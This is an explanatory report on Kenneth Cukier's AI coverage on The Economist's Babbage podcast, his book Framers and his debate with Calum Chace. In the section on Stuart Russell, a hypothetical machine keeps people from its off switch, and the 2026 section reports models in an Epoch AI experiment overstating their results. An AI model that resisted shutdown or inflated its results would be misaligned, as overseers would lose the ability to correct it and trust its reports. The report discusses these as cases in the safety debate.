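# Kenneth Cukier's Babbage podcast and its coverage of AI progress and risk

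## What is Babbage, and which of its AI episodes are Cukier's?

Babbage is a weekly science and technology podcast from The Economist. Its name honours Charles Babbage, an English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the 19th century. The programme covers subjects such as vaccines, rockets, fish farming and, increasingly, artificial intelligence (AI). Kenneth Cukier, an editor at The Economist, was the regular host until February 2022, when his colleague Alok Jha took over. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that brought AI to wide public attention, more than nine months later, so Jha hosted most of the episodes on chatbots and on the fear that AI could destroy humanity. Cukier came back to host a few, including an April 2023 episode about how worrying the new systems were.

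Cukier has spent most of his career writing about technology. Before joining The Economist, he worked for the International Herald Tribune in Paris and was technology editor of the Wall Street Journal Asia in Hong Kong, according to his literary agents at the Garamond Agency. He wrote the bestseller *Big Data* (2013) with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, then *Framers* (2021) with Mayer-Schönberger and Francis de Véricourt. *Framers* is about the limits of AI and about mental models, the simplified pictures of how something works that people use to reason about it. By 2023 he was The Economist's deputy executive editor.

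### How the programme changed

The Economist first used the name Babbage for a blog on science, technology and policy. By 23 September 2014, *Babbage* carried a weekly discussion among correspondents, which that week covered probes at Mars and laws for robots. The current podcast feed starts in May 2015. Its first episodes were very short, and the one for 13 May 2015 lasts six and a half minutes. Typical episodes ran for 15 to 20 minutes by 2018, about 25 by 2020 and around 40 by 2023. The publishing day moved from Wednesday to Tuesday in May 2021 and back in January 2023.

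The longer episodes also had a different format. In most of Cukier's years, Babbage was a short magazine programme with two or three unrelated items. On 3 February 2021, The Economist fitted a privacy quarrel between Facebook and Apple, an interview with the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge and the story of the LED into 27 minutes. By 2022, The Economist's *Best of our “Babbage” podcast in 2022* described the programme as a "deep dive on a different topic every week". Anyone who compares how Cukier and Jha treated AI is partly comparing these two formats. A guest with a third of a 27-minute programme has nine minutes, which is little time to explain how a machine might escape human control, let alone argue about it.

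In October 2023 The Economist put Babbage behind a paywall. Podnews' *The Economist announces the launch of Economist Podcasts+, an audio subscription service* gives the price as $4.90 or £4.90 a month, or $49 or £49 a year, with no extra charge for existing subscribers to The Economist. According to Axios' *The Economist adds podcast subscription tier* (2023), the paywall covered every show except the daily news podcast "The Intelligence", though some sample episodes would stay free. Thorpe (2023), in *How paid podcasts fit into The Economist’s subscription strategy*, counted The Economist among the first publishers to put podcasts behind a paywall. One reviewer on Apple's podcast store praised the interviews but wrote that the show had "lost a listener" over the change.

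The size of Babbage's audience is less certain. Shortly before the paywall went up, Press Gazette reported that The Economist had doubled its podcast audience in three years and that "The Intelligence" reached 2.5 million listeners a month. "The Intelligence" was the most popular of the shows, so Babbage had fewer listeners.

### When Cukier was host

The London Futurists podcast introduced Cukier, a guest in 2023, as the host of Babbage "for the past decade". The surviving episode notes, which are the publisher's brief descriptions of each programme, document a shorter period. They run from May 2015 to January 2024 in a copy on the audio player Winamp.

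The Economist's episode notes for 2015 named no host, though those for two holiday specials that December mentioned "our hosts". Cukier's name first appears on 11 May 2016, in an episode on yellow fever, and the first explicit credit, "Hosted by Kenneth Cukier", came three weeks later. By about May 2017, the feed description of The Economist's *Babbage* listed him as host every Wednesday. None of this disproves the claim that he hosted for a decade, since Babbage was on the air in 2014 and he may have presented it for years before the notes named him. It is fair to say that he began some time between about 2013 and the spring of 2016.

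Cukier was never the only host. From September to December 2017 the credited hosts were all colleagues of his, chiefly Jason Palmer, Tim Cross and Hal Hodson. Cukier's next credit is for 3 January 2018.

The end of Cukier's time as regular host is much easier to date. On 8 February 2022 he hosted "What is web3?", a 40-minute programme about a proposed internet built on blockchains, as The Economist's *Web3* page confirms. Jha hosted an episode about SpaceX's Starship rocket on 15 February, and nearly every weekly episode after that. The Economist seems not to have announced the change. Listeners may hardly have noticed it, because Jha had been presenting episodes since 2019 and the two men had shared the hosting in the autumn and winter of 2021. By October 2022 The Economist named Jha as host in its general description of the show, and it still does. SXSW London's speaker biography, *Alok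 Jha*, lists the broadcaster ITN and The Guardian newspaper among his former employers.

Credits on individual episodes are a safer way to date the change of host than biographies or the publisher's own descriptions, which can mislead. The festival HowTheLightGetsIn still billed Cukier as host in 2023. The heading of the Winamp copy also names him as host, but the newest episode listed there, from January 2024, is Jha's. The same list includes a trailer dated May 2015 that names Jha, years before he became host, so someone must have rewritten the text later without changing the date.

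### The terms

The AI that Cukier discussed in 2016 differed a good deal from the AI of 2023, and the vocabulary changed too. In 2019 The Economist described AI to Babbage's listeners as "the technique of using data and algorithms to make decisions" at least as well as people do. That nearly describes machine learning, which means building software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand. To predict breast cancer, for example, the software works through many scans from patients whose outcomes doctors already know, and adjusts itself until its predictions match those outcomes.

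Generative AI produces text, images, sound or code on request. The best-known kind is the large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which is trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by adding one small piece of text after another. In 2022 Babbage took up a related term, "foundation model", which covers any large model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs, from writing to drug discovery.

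Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. People disagree about which abilities count and how to test for them, and this affects when they expect AGI to arrive. Someone who requires consciousness or imagination will expect it later, or never, while someone who requires only performance at work may expect it soon.

In the debate about the dangers of AI, existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The control problem is how to ensure that a machine more capable than people does what people want. Failure to solve it could create an existential risk, and so could deliberate misuse of AI, such as using it to help make a biological weapon. Most of the harms that journalists report, such as biased decisions, fake videos and lost jobs, are much less severe, so a programme can cover the dangers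 of AI at length without mentioning extinction.

### Cukier's AI episodes

The table lists the main AI episodes for which The Economist's notes credit Cukier. It leaves out programmes in which AI came up only in passing.

| Date | Episode | Place of AI in it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2016 | What history might tell us about AI | One of three items |
| 27 July 2016 | When AI meets reality | One of three items |
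| 17 May 2017 | Megatech: Technology in 2050 | One of several subjects |
| 17 January 2018 | The ethics of AI | One of three items |
| 8 August 2018 | My corona | One of three items |
| 3 July 2019 | DeepMind games | Whole episode |
| 9 October 2019 | The promise and peril of AI | Whole episode |
| 27 November 2019 | AI: The end of the scientific method? | Whole episode |
| 3 February 2021 | Clash of the titans | One of three items |
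| 6 July 2021 | Urban jungles | One of three items |
| 27 July 2021 | Protein power | One of three items |
| 2 August 2022 | How AI cracked biology's biggest problem | Whole episode |
| 16 August 2022 | Could artificial intelligence become sentient? | Whole episode |
| 26 April 2023 | How worrying is generative AI? | Whole episode |
| 31 May 2023 | What if generative AI destroys biometric security? | Whole episode |
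| 2024 or later | Ruff translation, part two | Whole episode |

The three full-length AI episodes from Cukier's regular years all fall within five months of 2019. The last five rows are from after the handover. Between February 2022 and August 2023, The Economist credited him with seven episodes as a returning host. Four of them were about AI, a much higher share than in his regular years. The Economist's notes for the episode in the final row, on whether AI could decode animal communication, give no date, but they mention transcripts, which its notes for earlier years do not.

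The best-known interviews on generative AI are Jha's. He hosted the programme on GPT-4 with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in March 2023, and interviewed the internet pioneer Vint Cerf in July, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman in September and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li in November. He also presented the January 2024 episode with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, although The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked the questions. On 7 June 2022, almost six months before ChatGPT's release, Jha hosted a programme on foundation models, which The Economist reran that December as *The tech behind ChatGPT*.

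A few episodes can't be credited to either man. Tim Cross chaired a debate about the future of AI in October 2017, when the film "Blade Runner 2049" was released. "When an algorithm decides your fate", a May 2018 special, covered software that helps to choose job applicants and decide parole cases. Its notes don't name a host, so the presenter could be identified only from the recording.

### What the surviving evidence can support

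Much of what is publicly known about these programmes comes from the notes, which are good evidence for dates, guests, hosts and subjects but weak evidence for what anyone said. The 2022 dates, for example, match those in The Economist's listing on a second podcast directory. In the notes for February 2021, The Economist asked whether AI would put the world to rights, one day wipe humanity out, or do neither. It clearly wanted Wooldridge to address the question, but his answer, and whether Cukier pressed him on it, are on the recording. The notes are also written to make people listen, so an episode with an alarming question in its title may be calm.

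The views in an episode Cukier hosted are not necessarily his, because correspondents do much of the explaining on Babbage. In "How worrying is generative AI?", which he hosted, Abby Bertics and Arjun Ramani explained how the models work and what risks they pose, Callum Williams covered the economics, and the deputy editor, Tom Standage, covered regulation.

Recordings and transcripts would settle most of these doubts, but the paywall makes them harder to get. The free feed had an episode nearly every week before the paywall and roughly one a month afterwards, on 25 October, 22 November and 20 December 2023 and 24 January 2024. It is missing a 27 December interview with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which The Economist recommended to listeners a month later. Cukier may therefore have hosted other episodes after the autumn of 2023 that the free notes don't mention. The directory Play Podcasts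 now lists ten free episodes, dated 2015 to 2025, out of a run that had passed 440 by the start of 2024. The Economist began pointing listeners to transcripts in its 2024 episode notes, but the notes from Cukier's regular years mention none, so the audio is the most likely source of his exact words from that period.

Cukier's opinions are easier to find outside Babbage, in *Framers* and in interviews where he is the guest. On the London Futurists programme, he defended the view that AGI may be impossible.

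## How did Cukier's episodes present the promise and the dangers of AI?

AI was a regular subject on Babbage in Cukier's years, but it never dominated. The Economist put 140 episodes in the feed between January 2017 and early February 2020, excluding a gap from late July to early December 2018. Eleven of them, or about one in 13, have titles that plainly concern AI, algorithms or automation. Two date from 2017, five from the first half of 2018 and four from 2019. About as many episodes have titles that plainly concern space.

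The count is rough because The Economist's punning titles can obscure an episode's subject. "Deus ex machina", released on 19 October 2017, doesn't name AI, but it must be the debate on the future of AI that Tim Cross chaired that month. "Of machines and men" was mainly about Neuralink, Elon Musk's company for connecting computers to brains, though its title suggests AI. "Paranoid android" came out on the day in July 2018 when the European Commission fined Google over its Android phone software, and was probably about that. Other episodes covered AI without mentioning it in the title, such as "Anticipating terrorism", from May 2017, which included an interview about using AI to spot extremists early. Cukier also did not host all eleven episodes.

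### From insurance claims to chess

Cukier's first AI episodes leaned towards optimism. In June 2016 he hosted the Babbage episode *What history might tell us about AI*. Its notes mention widespread concern about AI's impact, followed by the question of whether history could "suggest a brighter future". The same week, The Economist published a special report on AI that compared modern fears with the 19th-century debate over how machinery would affect workers. That history is fairly encouraging about jobs, since industrial economies did create new work, though many people suffered in the meantime. It is much less useful for judging a danger without precedent, such as a machine that people can't control.

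Five weeks later, The Economist released *When AI meets reality*, on how AI could "leave the lab and get down to business". Cukier's guest was Alexandre Dalyac, a founder of Tractable, a London company now best known for software that assesses car damage from photographs so that insurers can settle claims faster. Such software does one narrow job, and when it gets an estimate wrong, someone loses money and a human assessor can step in. An interview about such a company would naturally focus on whether the product works and who will pay for it. The notes mention long-term risks only in connection with a separate item on air pollution.

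In July 2019 Cukier devoted a whole episode, The Economist's *DeepMind games*, to AI. His main guest was Demis Hassabis, a childhood chess prodigy who co-founded DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. Hassabis explained why games are a testing ground for algorithms and which real-world problems he hoped to tackle next. Games suit AI research because the rules are fixed, the result is clear, and a computer can easily play millions of times. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. At first it moved more or less at random, and after each game it adjusted itself to favour the moves that had led to wins. Within hours it was stronger than the best conventional chess program.

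Another of Cukier's episodes presented AI as something like a brilliant and slightly odd teacher. He asked the chess players Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, and the chess historian Dominic Lawson, what AlphaZero could teach human players, among other things. Sadler and Regan's book about AlphaZero's strategy, *Game Changer*, draws lessons from the program's games, such as giving up pieces for a lasting attack.

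Chess is also an unusually safe setting for a powerful machine, because everyone agrees on what winning means and nothing AlphaZero does to win can hurt anybody. Outside games, people have to decide what the machine should aim for, and they can get that wrong.

Hassabis appeared twice more in Cukier's AI episodes, in November 2019 and August 2022, both times on what AI could do for science. In 2022 The Economist invited him to explain how DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the 3D shape of almost all known proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body, so the predictions help researchers design drugs, including for diseases that the industry neglects. Cukier had already covered AlphaFold in July 2021. In March that year he had looked into AI in medicine "first hand", in an item The Economist billed as "an AI for an eye".

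### "The promise and peril of AI"

Cukier's broadest treatment of the subject is *The promise and peril of AI*, an episode from 9 October 2019. In the episode notes, The Economist describes AI as on its way to becoming a mainstream technology, as important as electricity or computing. "But in order to flourish it needs to overcome several challenges", the notes continue, and The Economist names four: privacy, market concentration, safety and explainability (being able to say why a system reached its answer). Cukier talks to experts about the benefits and risks, and about "why it is so important that we deploy the technology".

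It had a strong list of guests for a 28-minute episode. Yoshua Bengio had just shared the Turing award, computing's highest honour, for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Andrew Ng had helped to set up Google's deep-learning team and run AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, studies AI as a way of making predictions cheaper. Catherine Havasi works on giving computers common sense. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the field's standard textbook and is one of the best-known researchers to warn that people could lose control of AI.

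The notes are worded so that AI's flourishing is the goal and the dangers are obstacles to it, which biases the discussion in AI's favor. A listener who accepts this framing has already accepted that AI should spread, and the only question left is how. Safety is third of the four dangers listed, after market concentration, and could mean either a self-driving car that brakes too late or a machine that nobody can stop.

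A kinder reading is possible, since an engineer who insists that a bridge must hold before it opens is hardly playing down the danger of collapse. Russell has made a similar comparison. He says civil engineers don't treat bridges that stay up as a specialty, and he thinks AI researchers should regard safety in the same way. But a bridge stays shut until inspectors approve it, while companies in 2019 could deploy AI without solving any of the four problems. Google and Facebook had flourished despite worries about privacy and market concentration.

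### Russell's control problem

The notes don't record what each guest argued, but Russell set out his position in his book *Human Compatible*, which came out the same week. Engineers normally build AI by giving a machine an objective and letting it find the best way to achieve it. Russell objects that people can't write down everything they care about. The machine gives no weight to whatever they leave out, so it may sacrifice any amount of it to score slightly better on its objective.

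In one of his examples, people ask a future machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It designs a catalyst that does the job quickly, but the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people suffocate. Nobody had told the machine to keep the air breathable, because it wouldn't occur to anyone to say so.

A weak machine with the same instruction would be harmless, since it couldn't invent the catalyst. A more capable machine is more dangerous because it can find more ways to reach its goal, including some that nobody thought to forbid. It might also be hard to turn off. It can't fix the oceans while it is off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch, even if it hates nobody and has no wish to live.

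Russell's remedy is to build machines that pursue what people want while remaining unsure what that is. Such a machine would learn people's preferences from their behaviour, and would ask before it altered the atmosphere. If someone tried to switch it off, it would treat that as evidence that it was about to do harm, and let them. Russell acknowledges that much of this remains to be worked out. People disagree with each other, act against their own interests and change their minds, sometimes because a machine has influenced them.

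He applies the argument to today's machines as well as future ones. On *The ethics of AI*, an edition of BBC World Service's Business Daily, he discussed mistakes in the objectives people set for existing systems and recommended caution rather than terror. In *The promises and perils of AI*, a World Economic Forum podcast interview with nearly the same title as Cukier's episode, he also discussed the longer term, including when machines might overtake people in every activity.

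### Ng's reply, and Bengio's change of mind

Ng had given the most quoted answer to such warnings in 2015. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars, which people might face one day but hadn't yet even landed on. He thought talk of evil machines distracted from the more pressing problem of job losses. A year later, in an article for Harvard Business Review, he gave managers the rule of thumb that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. If that was the limit of AI's abilities, a machine that could outwit humanity was a long way off. The rule is now badly out of date, since AI systems write entire computer programs.

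Ng also liked to call AI "the new electricity", and the notes for Cukier's episode begin with much the same comparison. It suits Ng's side of the argument because electricity doesn't pursue goals. It kills people through accidents and bad wiring, and societies manage those dangers with standards and inspectors.

Russell answers the Mars remark in *Human Compatible*. Companies are spending heavily to reach human-level AI, so he thinks a better analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe on arrival. He also points out that a machine doesn't have to be evil to do great harm, because it could do so while carrying out its instructions. On that point Russell's argument is stronger than Ng's. Ng's better argument is about timing. In 2015 nobody knew what a highly capable AI would look like, and safety research on the wrong design might have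 been wasted. How much that matters depends on how soon such systems arrive and how long it takes to make them safe.

Bengio has changed his mind on the first of those questions. At the time of his Babbage appearance, he spoke publicly about nearer dangers such as autonomous weapons and thought human-level AI was probably decades or even centuries away. ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to revise that estimate. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, which Ng opposed. In May he signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That July he and Russell testified before a US Senate subcommittee, where Bengio said human-level AI might be only years or a couple of decades away.

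Bengio, a Turing award winner and one of Cukier's five guests, had come to share Russell's concern about AI safety by 2023. He chaired an international scientific report on the subject and, in 2025, founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation that tries to design safer AI. In 2019, however, most AI researchers' views were closer to The Economist's list, which put safety third.

### The dangers, one by one

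Most of the dangers in Cukier's other episodes were more immediate than those Russell described. In April 2017, when The Economist listed Cukier as the regular host, an item in "Defending data" covered how people can teach computers "to avoid racist behaviour". Software that learns from human records or writing can pick up the prejudices in them, and the programme focused on correcting that.

Another item in the same episode explored a possible privacy charter that would let companies profit from data while protecting the people the data described. As in 2019, the aim was to remove an objection so that the business could go ahead. A month later, Babbage discussed whether governments should break up the five technology companies that held most of the world's data, which would have cost the industry much more.

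Cukier discussed AI's effect on jobs in July 2018 in The Economist's *The Roboburger*, which was partly about whether robots would replace chefs. "Working AI to five", from that March, probably dealt with work too, judging by its title, but the title doesn't show who hosted it. Cukier returned to the subject in April 2023 with *How worrying is generative AI?*. This time, the people uneasy about their jobs were white-collar professionals and those who write, draw or make music for a living. According to the episode notes, automation is not new, but the speed and hype this time "can seem alarming". The last item was about regulating AI without hindering innovation.

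Opacity got the fullest treatment, as the main theme of The Economist's *When an algorithm decides your fate* (2018), the special on hiring and parole software (host unknown). The programme examined how the algorithms reached their decisions and what would happen if they made a mistake. A prisoner who can't find out why the software rated him a risk has little chance of showing that the rating was wrong.

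Cukier returned to the problem of opacity in November 2019 with The Economist's *AI: The end of the scientific method?*, an episode about researchers who use AI to invent medicines and materials. Scientists traditionally propose an explanation and then test it, but AI lets them try huge numbers of possibilities and keep whatever works, an approach the episode notes call "radical empiricism". Cukier asked whether this would produce answers that people can't understand. His guests included Hassabis, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, a philosopher of science, two venture capitalists and James Field of LabGenius, an AI drug-discovery company.

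Opacity matters less here than in a parole hearing. Doctors have long prescribed drugs they didn't fully understand because trials showed that patients got better, but nobody can run a trial on one prisoner's future. The bigger worry for science is that a method that offers no explanations may fail without warning in new conditions.

Loss of control is harder to find. Russell's presence on the 2019 episode suggests that it came up there. Cukier hosted "The ethics of AI" in January 2018, but it was one of three items, and the title could cover almost anything. The clearest reference to extinction is the question about humanity's destruction in the notes for The Economist's *Clash of the titans*, an episode from February 2021. Cukier's chosen guest was Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford computer scientist who had doubted in his 2020 history of AI, *The Road to Conscious Machines*, that machines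 would soon match human intelligence, let alone take over.

In July 2021 Cukier interviewed Kate Crawford about AI's hidden harms, which in her book *Atlas of AI* include those from mining, energy use and poorly paid labour. In August 2022, after a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, Cukier asked whether AI could become conscious and whether society was ready for the ethical and legal consequences. A conscious machine might itself suffer, whereas the usual worry is that AI will harm people.

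Babbage covered impersonation twice. In April 2017 it discussed software that could copy a person's voice, and what this meant "in an era of fake news". In May 2023 Cukier hosted a 39-minute episode on the danger of fraud, built around a thought experiment in which fake audio and video defeat biometric security, the systems that recognise people by their faces, voices or fingerprints. The security technologist Bruce Schneier explained the risks, and Katina Michael of Arizona State University discussed a drastic alternative, implants that prove who someone is. Tim Cross then weighed up how much of this was likely to happen.

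### Talking to animals

Cukier's most recent AI programmes in the free feed are a two-part series on animal communication. They come just after an early 2025 interview with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, so they date from about the same time. In the first part, Cukier asked whether animals have language. His guests were his colleague Abby Bertics, Robert Berwick of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Federico Rossano of the University of California, San Diego. The answer affects what AI could achieve, since software can translate dolphin whistles only if they carry meanings that people could express.

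The second part, about the software, featured Denise Herzing, founder of the Wild Dolphin Project, and Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to study animal communication. The Economist asked whether Raskin's work might one day let people speak to other species, and what else they might learn from it. Raskin is also well known for his warnings about AI. In 2023 he and Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, argued in a widely watched talk, "The A.I. Dilemma", that companies were releasing powerful systems too fast. Talking to animals also has risks, because machine-made calls could confuse or disturb them. None of these dangers appear in the notes for Cukier's episode.

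## What does Cukier think AI can do, and how far ahead should journalists look?

Cukier describes himself as an optimist about AI, yet he doubts that a machine will ever match the human mind. In 2021, when *Framers* came out, he based this view mainly on how people reason. Since then he has drawn more on spirituality, which is much harder to test.

### The argument of *Framers*

The book *Framers* grew out of criticism that Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger had trusted correlations too much and given up on causes in *Big Data*. In a podcast interview from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET), also titled *Framers*, Cukier replied that they had always assumed people would need a model to make sense of data. The new book was about the models in people's heads.

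In *Framers*, Cukier, Mayer-Schönberger and de Véricourt argue that people are good at making decisions because they can picture realities that the data don't contain. A mental model, or frame, starts with causality, a belief about what makes things happen. It lets people imagine counterfactuals, or ways the world could be but isn't, within constraints that keep them realistic enough to act on. When a frame stops working, people can swap it for another, which Cukier calls reframing. He believes machines can't do this.

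One of Cukier's examples is climate science, where a record of rising temperatures can't by itself show that people are to blame. In the 1850s Eunice Foote found that sunlight heated carbon dioxide more than ordinary air and that the gas took longer to cool, which pointed to a cause. In the 1980s Inez Fung used a computer model to compare the Earth as it is with an Earth without people, an experiment nobody could run on the real planet.

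The book also looks at the people behind AI's successes, such as the discovery of the antibiotic halicin. De Véricourt retold the story in ESMT Berlin's *To win with AI, focus on our humanity*. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained software on more than 2,300 compounds, then used it to search thousands of molecules for one that might kill bacteria. They found halicin, which killed 35 drug-resistant strains in a way that no known antibiotic did. De Véricourt credits the researchers, who framed the problem, though headlines credited AI. He makes the same point about the OpenAI bots that beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2 in 2019. The bots played millions of games, but people had to define what counted as a reward.

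The software could still have contributed something original even though people set up both projects, just as a detective can solve a crime that a client hired him to investigate.

Cukier told INET that if you take a few squares out of a chessboard, a person will adapt while the computer will "fall down completely". That was roughly true of the best chess programs then. When DeepMind tried AlphaZero on variants of chess in 2020, it had to train the program from scratch for each one. A large language model may play badly, but it doesn't need retraining, because anyone can describe the missing squares to it in a sentence. Cukier also said that a person who has seen butter melt on a stove can work out what zinc will do in a furnace, and that AI can't. Chatbots now answer such questions easily.

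His reply, in AI and Faith's *Featured Interview with Kenneth Cukier*, was that the human advantages were "even clearer than ever" (Daily Quaker's *What humans can do that machines can’t* dates the interview to 2024). Language models make things up, which he takes as a sign that they have no inherent sense of cause and effect. When they answer well, he credits the human frames in their training data and the people who score a model's trial answers so that developers can steer it away from bad ones.

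Under this explanation, machines are responsible for every failure and people for every success, so it's hard to see what performance could count against it. People also learn most of their frames from parents, teachers and books, yet we still credit them with thinking for themselves when they use those frames. If a model can learn a frame from human writing and apply it correctly to a new case, it can already do much of what Cukier reserved for people. The claim that machines can't invent a frame of their own still needs testing.

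### The evidence of 2026

Mathematics gives the strongest evidence against him. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). By July someone using Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), thought it highly unlikely that brute force would have found it. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers.

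The LessWrong writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. AI's answers to open problems can't have been in its training data, since nobody had them. Most of its results weren't lucky finds of a single exception either. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results, a smaller share than in human work over the past decade.

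This is strong evidence against the idea that machines can't handle counterfactuals and constraints, because a proof by contradiction starts by supposing something false and works out, under strict rules, what would follow.

Success on these mathematical problems is weaker evidence about whether AI can reframe problems, because people had posed them and mathematics has an exact test of success. AI can also break records with an existing method. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches found elliptic curves of higher rank than any known before. Higher rank means, loosely, a richer supply of rational solutions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026), the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies had pioneered 20 years earlier.

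An experiment by the research group Epoch AI came closer to the ability Cukier has in mind. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human-designed one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but the method wasn't new to them.

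Cukier could fairly cite this result, though it shows only that two models failed at one task. The comparison also favored humans, because Epoch chose a human idea that had worked, and many human researchers' ideas don't. The evidence overall suggests that machines can now be highly original when the goal is clear and they can check their work. They seem much less reliable at deciding what is worth trying, which gives humans an advantage that may not last.

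Demis Hassabis has suggested a test that would be much harder to explain away. It would involve training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Einstein reframed gravity, in Cukier's sense, by describing it as curved space and time instead of a force.

Cukier now gives machines more credit for discovery. In Digital Disruption's *Go All In on AI*, an interview from 2025 or later quoted here from a rough transcript, he said that AI's "real gem" was its ability "to pierce the frontier of knowledge". He described Google software that could tell men from women by retinal scans, with about 97% accuracy by his account. Eye specialists hadn't known this was possible. He expects AI to reach valid conclusions that people can't follow, and asked what society will do when AI makes errors in cancer diagnoses or rocket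 launches.

### The argument with Calum Chace

Cukier made a broader case against AGI in the London Futurists podcast *A defence of human uniqueness against AI encroachment, with Kenn Cukier*, released on 19 April 2023 but recorded before GPT-4 came out in March. The hosts were David Wood and Calum Chace, who has written books on superintelligence and the future of jobs. In *Most media coverage of AI is weak*, Chace later summarised Cukier's arguments and answered most of them. Chace is a friendly opponent paraphrasing Cukier, so the wording may not be Cukier's. His summary also contains factual errors. He attributes the pause letter of March 2023 to the Future of Humanity Institute instead of the Future of Life Institute, and repeats a story that the Voyager spacecraft carry no Bach, although they do.

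Cukier began by saying that people mean different things by AGI. He called the idea of an AI with all the cognitive abilities of an adult human "crazy" and unattainable. He also thought it undesirable, since people fall in love, smoke and get confused about maths. But a machine could do a person's work without copying habits such as smoking. Chace agrees that the concept is tricky, because human abilities vary so much, but a vague definition doesn't make a powerful machine impossible. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) told an audience at Google DeepMind that he wasn't convinced AGI was well defined but was "completely willing to accept" very powerful AI. He sees a continuum, with no clear point at which AGI arrives.

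They also disagreed about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Cukier said that machines had passed it years earlier, and that it had turned out to measure human frailty and deception. Chace replied that this was true only of tests lasting a few minutes. He prefers one that lasts at least 24 hours and uses judges who know AI well, like the one the futurist Ray Kurzweil has bet $20,000 that a machine will pass by 2029. A longer test would be harder to pass by trickery, but Cukier's objection still partly holds, because a machine would have to hide anything it did better than people. Chace also says the test identifies consciousness, which is doubtful because the judges see only what the machine writes.

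On art, Chace replied that machines can write music in the style of Bach that moves listeners even more than the original. Cukier answered that machines imitate existing creators and can't found a new kind of art, as people often have. Chace's example doesn't meet this objection, because the style is still Bach's however good the imitation. But hardly any human composers have founded a new kind of music either, so Cukier's standard would exclude nearly everyone, and it is little help in judging whether AI could take over most paid creative work.

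Cukier relied most on faith when discussing consciousness. He believes human intelligence has a magical, spiritual dimension that no machine can reproduce, so machines can never become conscious. Chace asked him to imagine a patient with a fatal brain disease whose doctors replace the neurons one at a time with silicon copies. If the patient ends up unconscious, when did consciousness disappear? No single neuron seems important enough to make the difference. The philosopher David Chalmers takes a similar argument further. If each copy does exactly what the old neuron did, the patient will keep describing vivid colours and pains. Anyone who thinks the experience is fading must accept that the patient is badly wrong about their own experience and can't notice.

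That makes Cukier's position uncomfortable but doesn't refute it. The story assumes that silicon can do everything that matters in a neuron, which a believer in a life force would deny. Even if Chace is right about the patient, he has shown only that a faithful copy of a brain could be conscious, and chatbots aren't copies of brains. The dispute also matters less for safety than it might seem, because Russell's imaginary machine could use up the oxygen without feeling anything.

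Chace has a better answer to the claim that people can't build a mind because they don't understand how one works. The Wright brothers flew without understanding how birds fly, and engineers built steam engines before anyone knew the laws of thermodynamics. Chace goes too far in saying that the Wrights didn't understand their own machines, since they had tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. But they didn't need a complete theory, and neither do AI developers, who already train systems they can't fully explain. This success isn't reassuring, because people can more easily lose control of a machine that nobody understands.

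Finally, Cukier called trying to build AGI the height of human hubris, and even idolatrous, because people would be trying to become godlike. Chace ends the post there without replying. Hubris may be a reason not to try, but it isn't evidence that the attempt will fail.

Religion has become a larger theme in Cukier's later work. In the AI and Faith interview, he said he was writing a book on spirituality and AI, about a human "capacity for the transcendent" and the wisdom of not knowing. Cukier, a Quaker, contrasted AI, which uses information, with people who find answers in "the still, small voice within". He also spoke about spirituality and a new humanism in Keen On America's *EPISODE 1929*. In AI and Faith's *Where AI and Religion Meet*, he discussed sentience and AGI with the head of the John Templeton Foundation.

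According to the notes for *Is Spirituality Necessary For AGI?*, an undated podcast debate, Cukier thinks AI excels at logos, or rational thought, but lacks mythos, the spiritual side of being human. The debate also covered what this means for existential risk. In November 2025 he taught an online course for Quakers on AI. The course announcement, Woodbrooke's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists new religions that worship AI, the problem of aligning AI with human values, and weapons that might "wipe us out".

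Cukier may be right that people have a spiritual life that machines lack, and many would find that important in itself, but it is a poor guide to what machines will be able to do. An employer judges a diagnosis or a computer program by its correctness, whether or not its author has an inner voice.

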